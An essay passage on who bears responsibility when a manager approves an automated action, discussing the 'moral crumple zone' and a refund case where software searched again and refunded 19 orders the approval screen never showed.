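One objection to approval steps is that they protect the company more than anyone else. The log includes the manager's name, but not the names of the developer who stored a search instead of a list or the person who decided that the screen needn't mention a second search. When something goes wrong, the manager who clicked is the easiest person to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas here a person absorbs the blame and protects the system.

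The objection is right about any approver who couldn't have known what the action would do. It would be unfair to blame her for choosing wrongly between EffectMatch's paired actions, which looked identical beforehand. An organisation can be just as unfair even with a good approval screen, by giving her 80 requests in an afternoon or by treating every refusal as a delay she has to justify.

However, removing the approver's name wouldn't make the developer accountable, and some approvers are careless. If the screen had shown 31 orders and 1,310 euros, and the manager had approved them without reading them even though she had time, she would bear part of the responsibility. A detailed record can also clear her, but if the only entry is "approved 13:55", she has no defence except her own word.

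It is fairer to assign responsibility according to what each person could have known and changed, so the record must cover more people than the approver. If it includes the versions of the screen and the policy, the shop can find out who wrote them. It should also include how many requests the approver had that day and whether she could refuse or ask a question. In the refund case, the manager is responsible for the 12 orders she saw. Whoever let the software search again without telling her is responsible for the other 19. If the owner made that decision to save development time, the owner is responsible for them.
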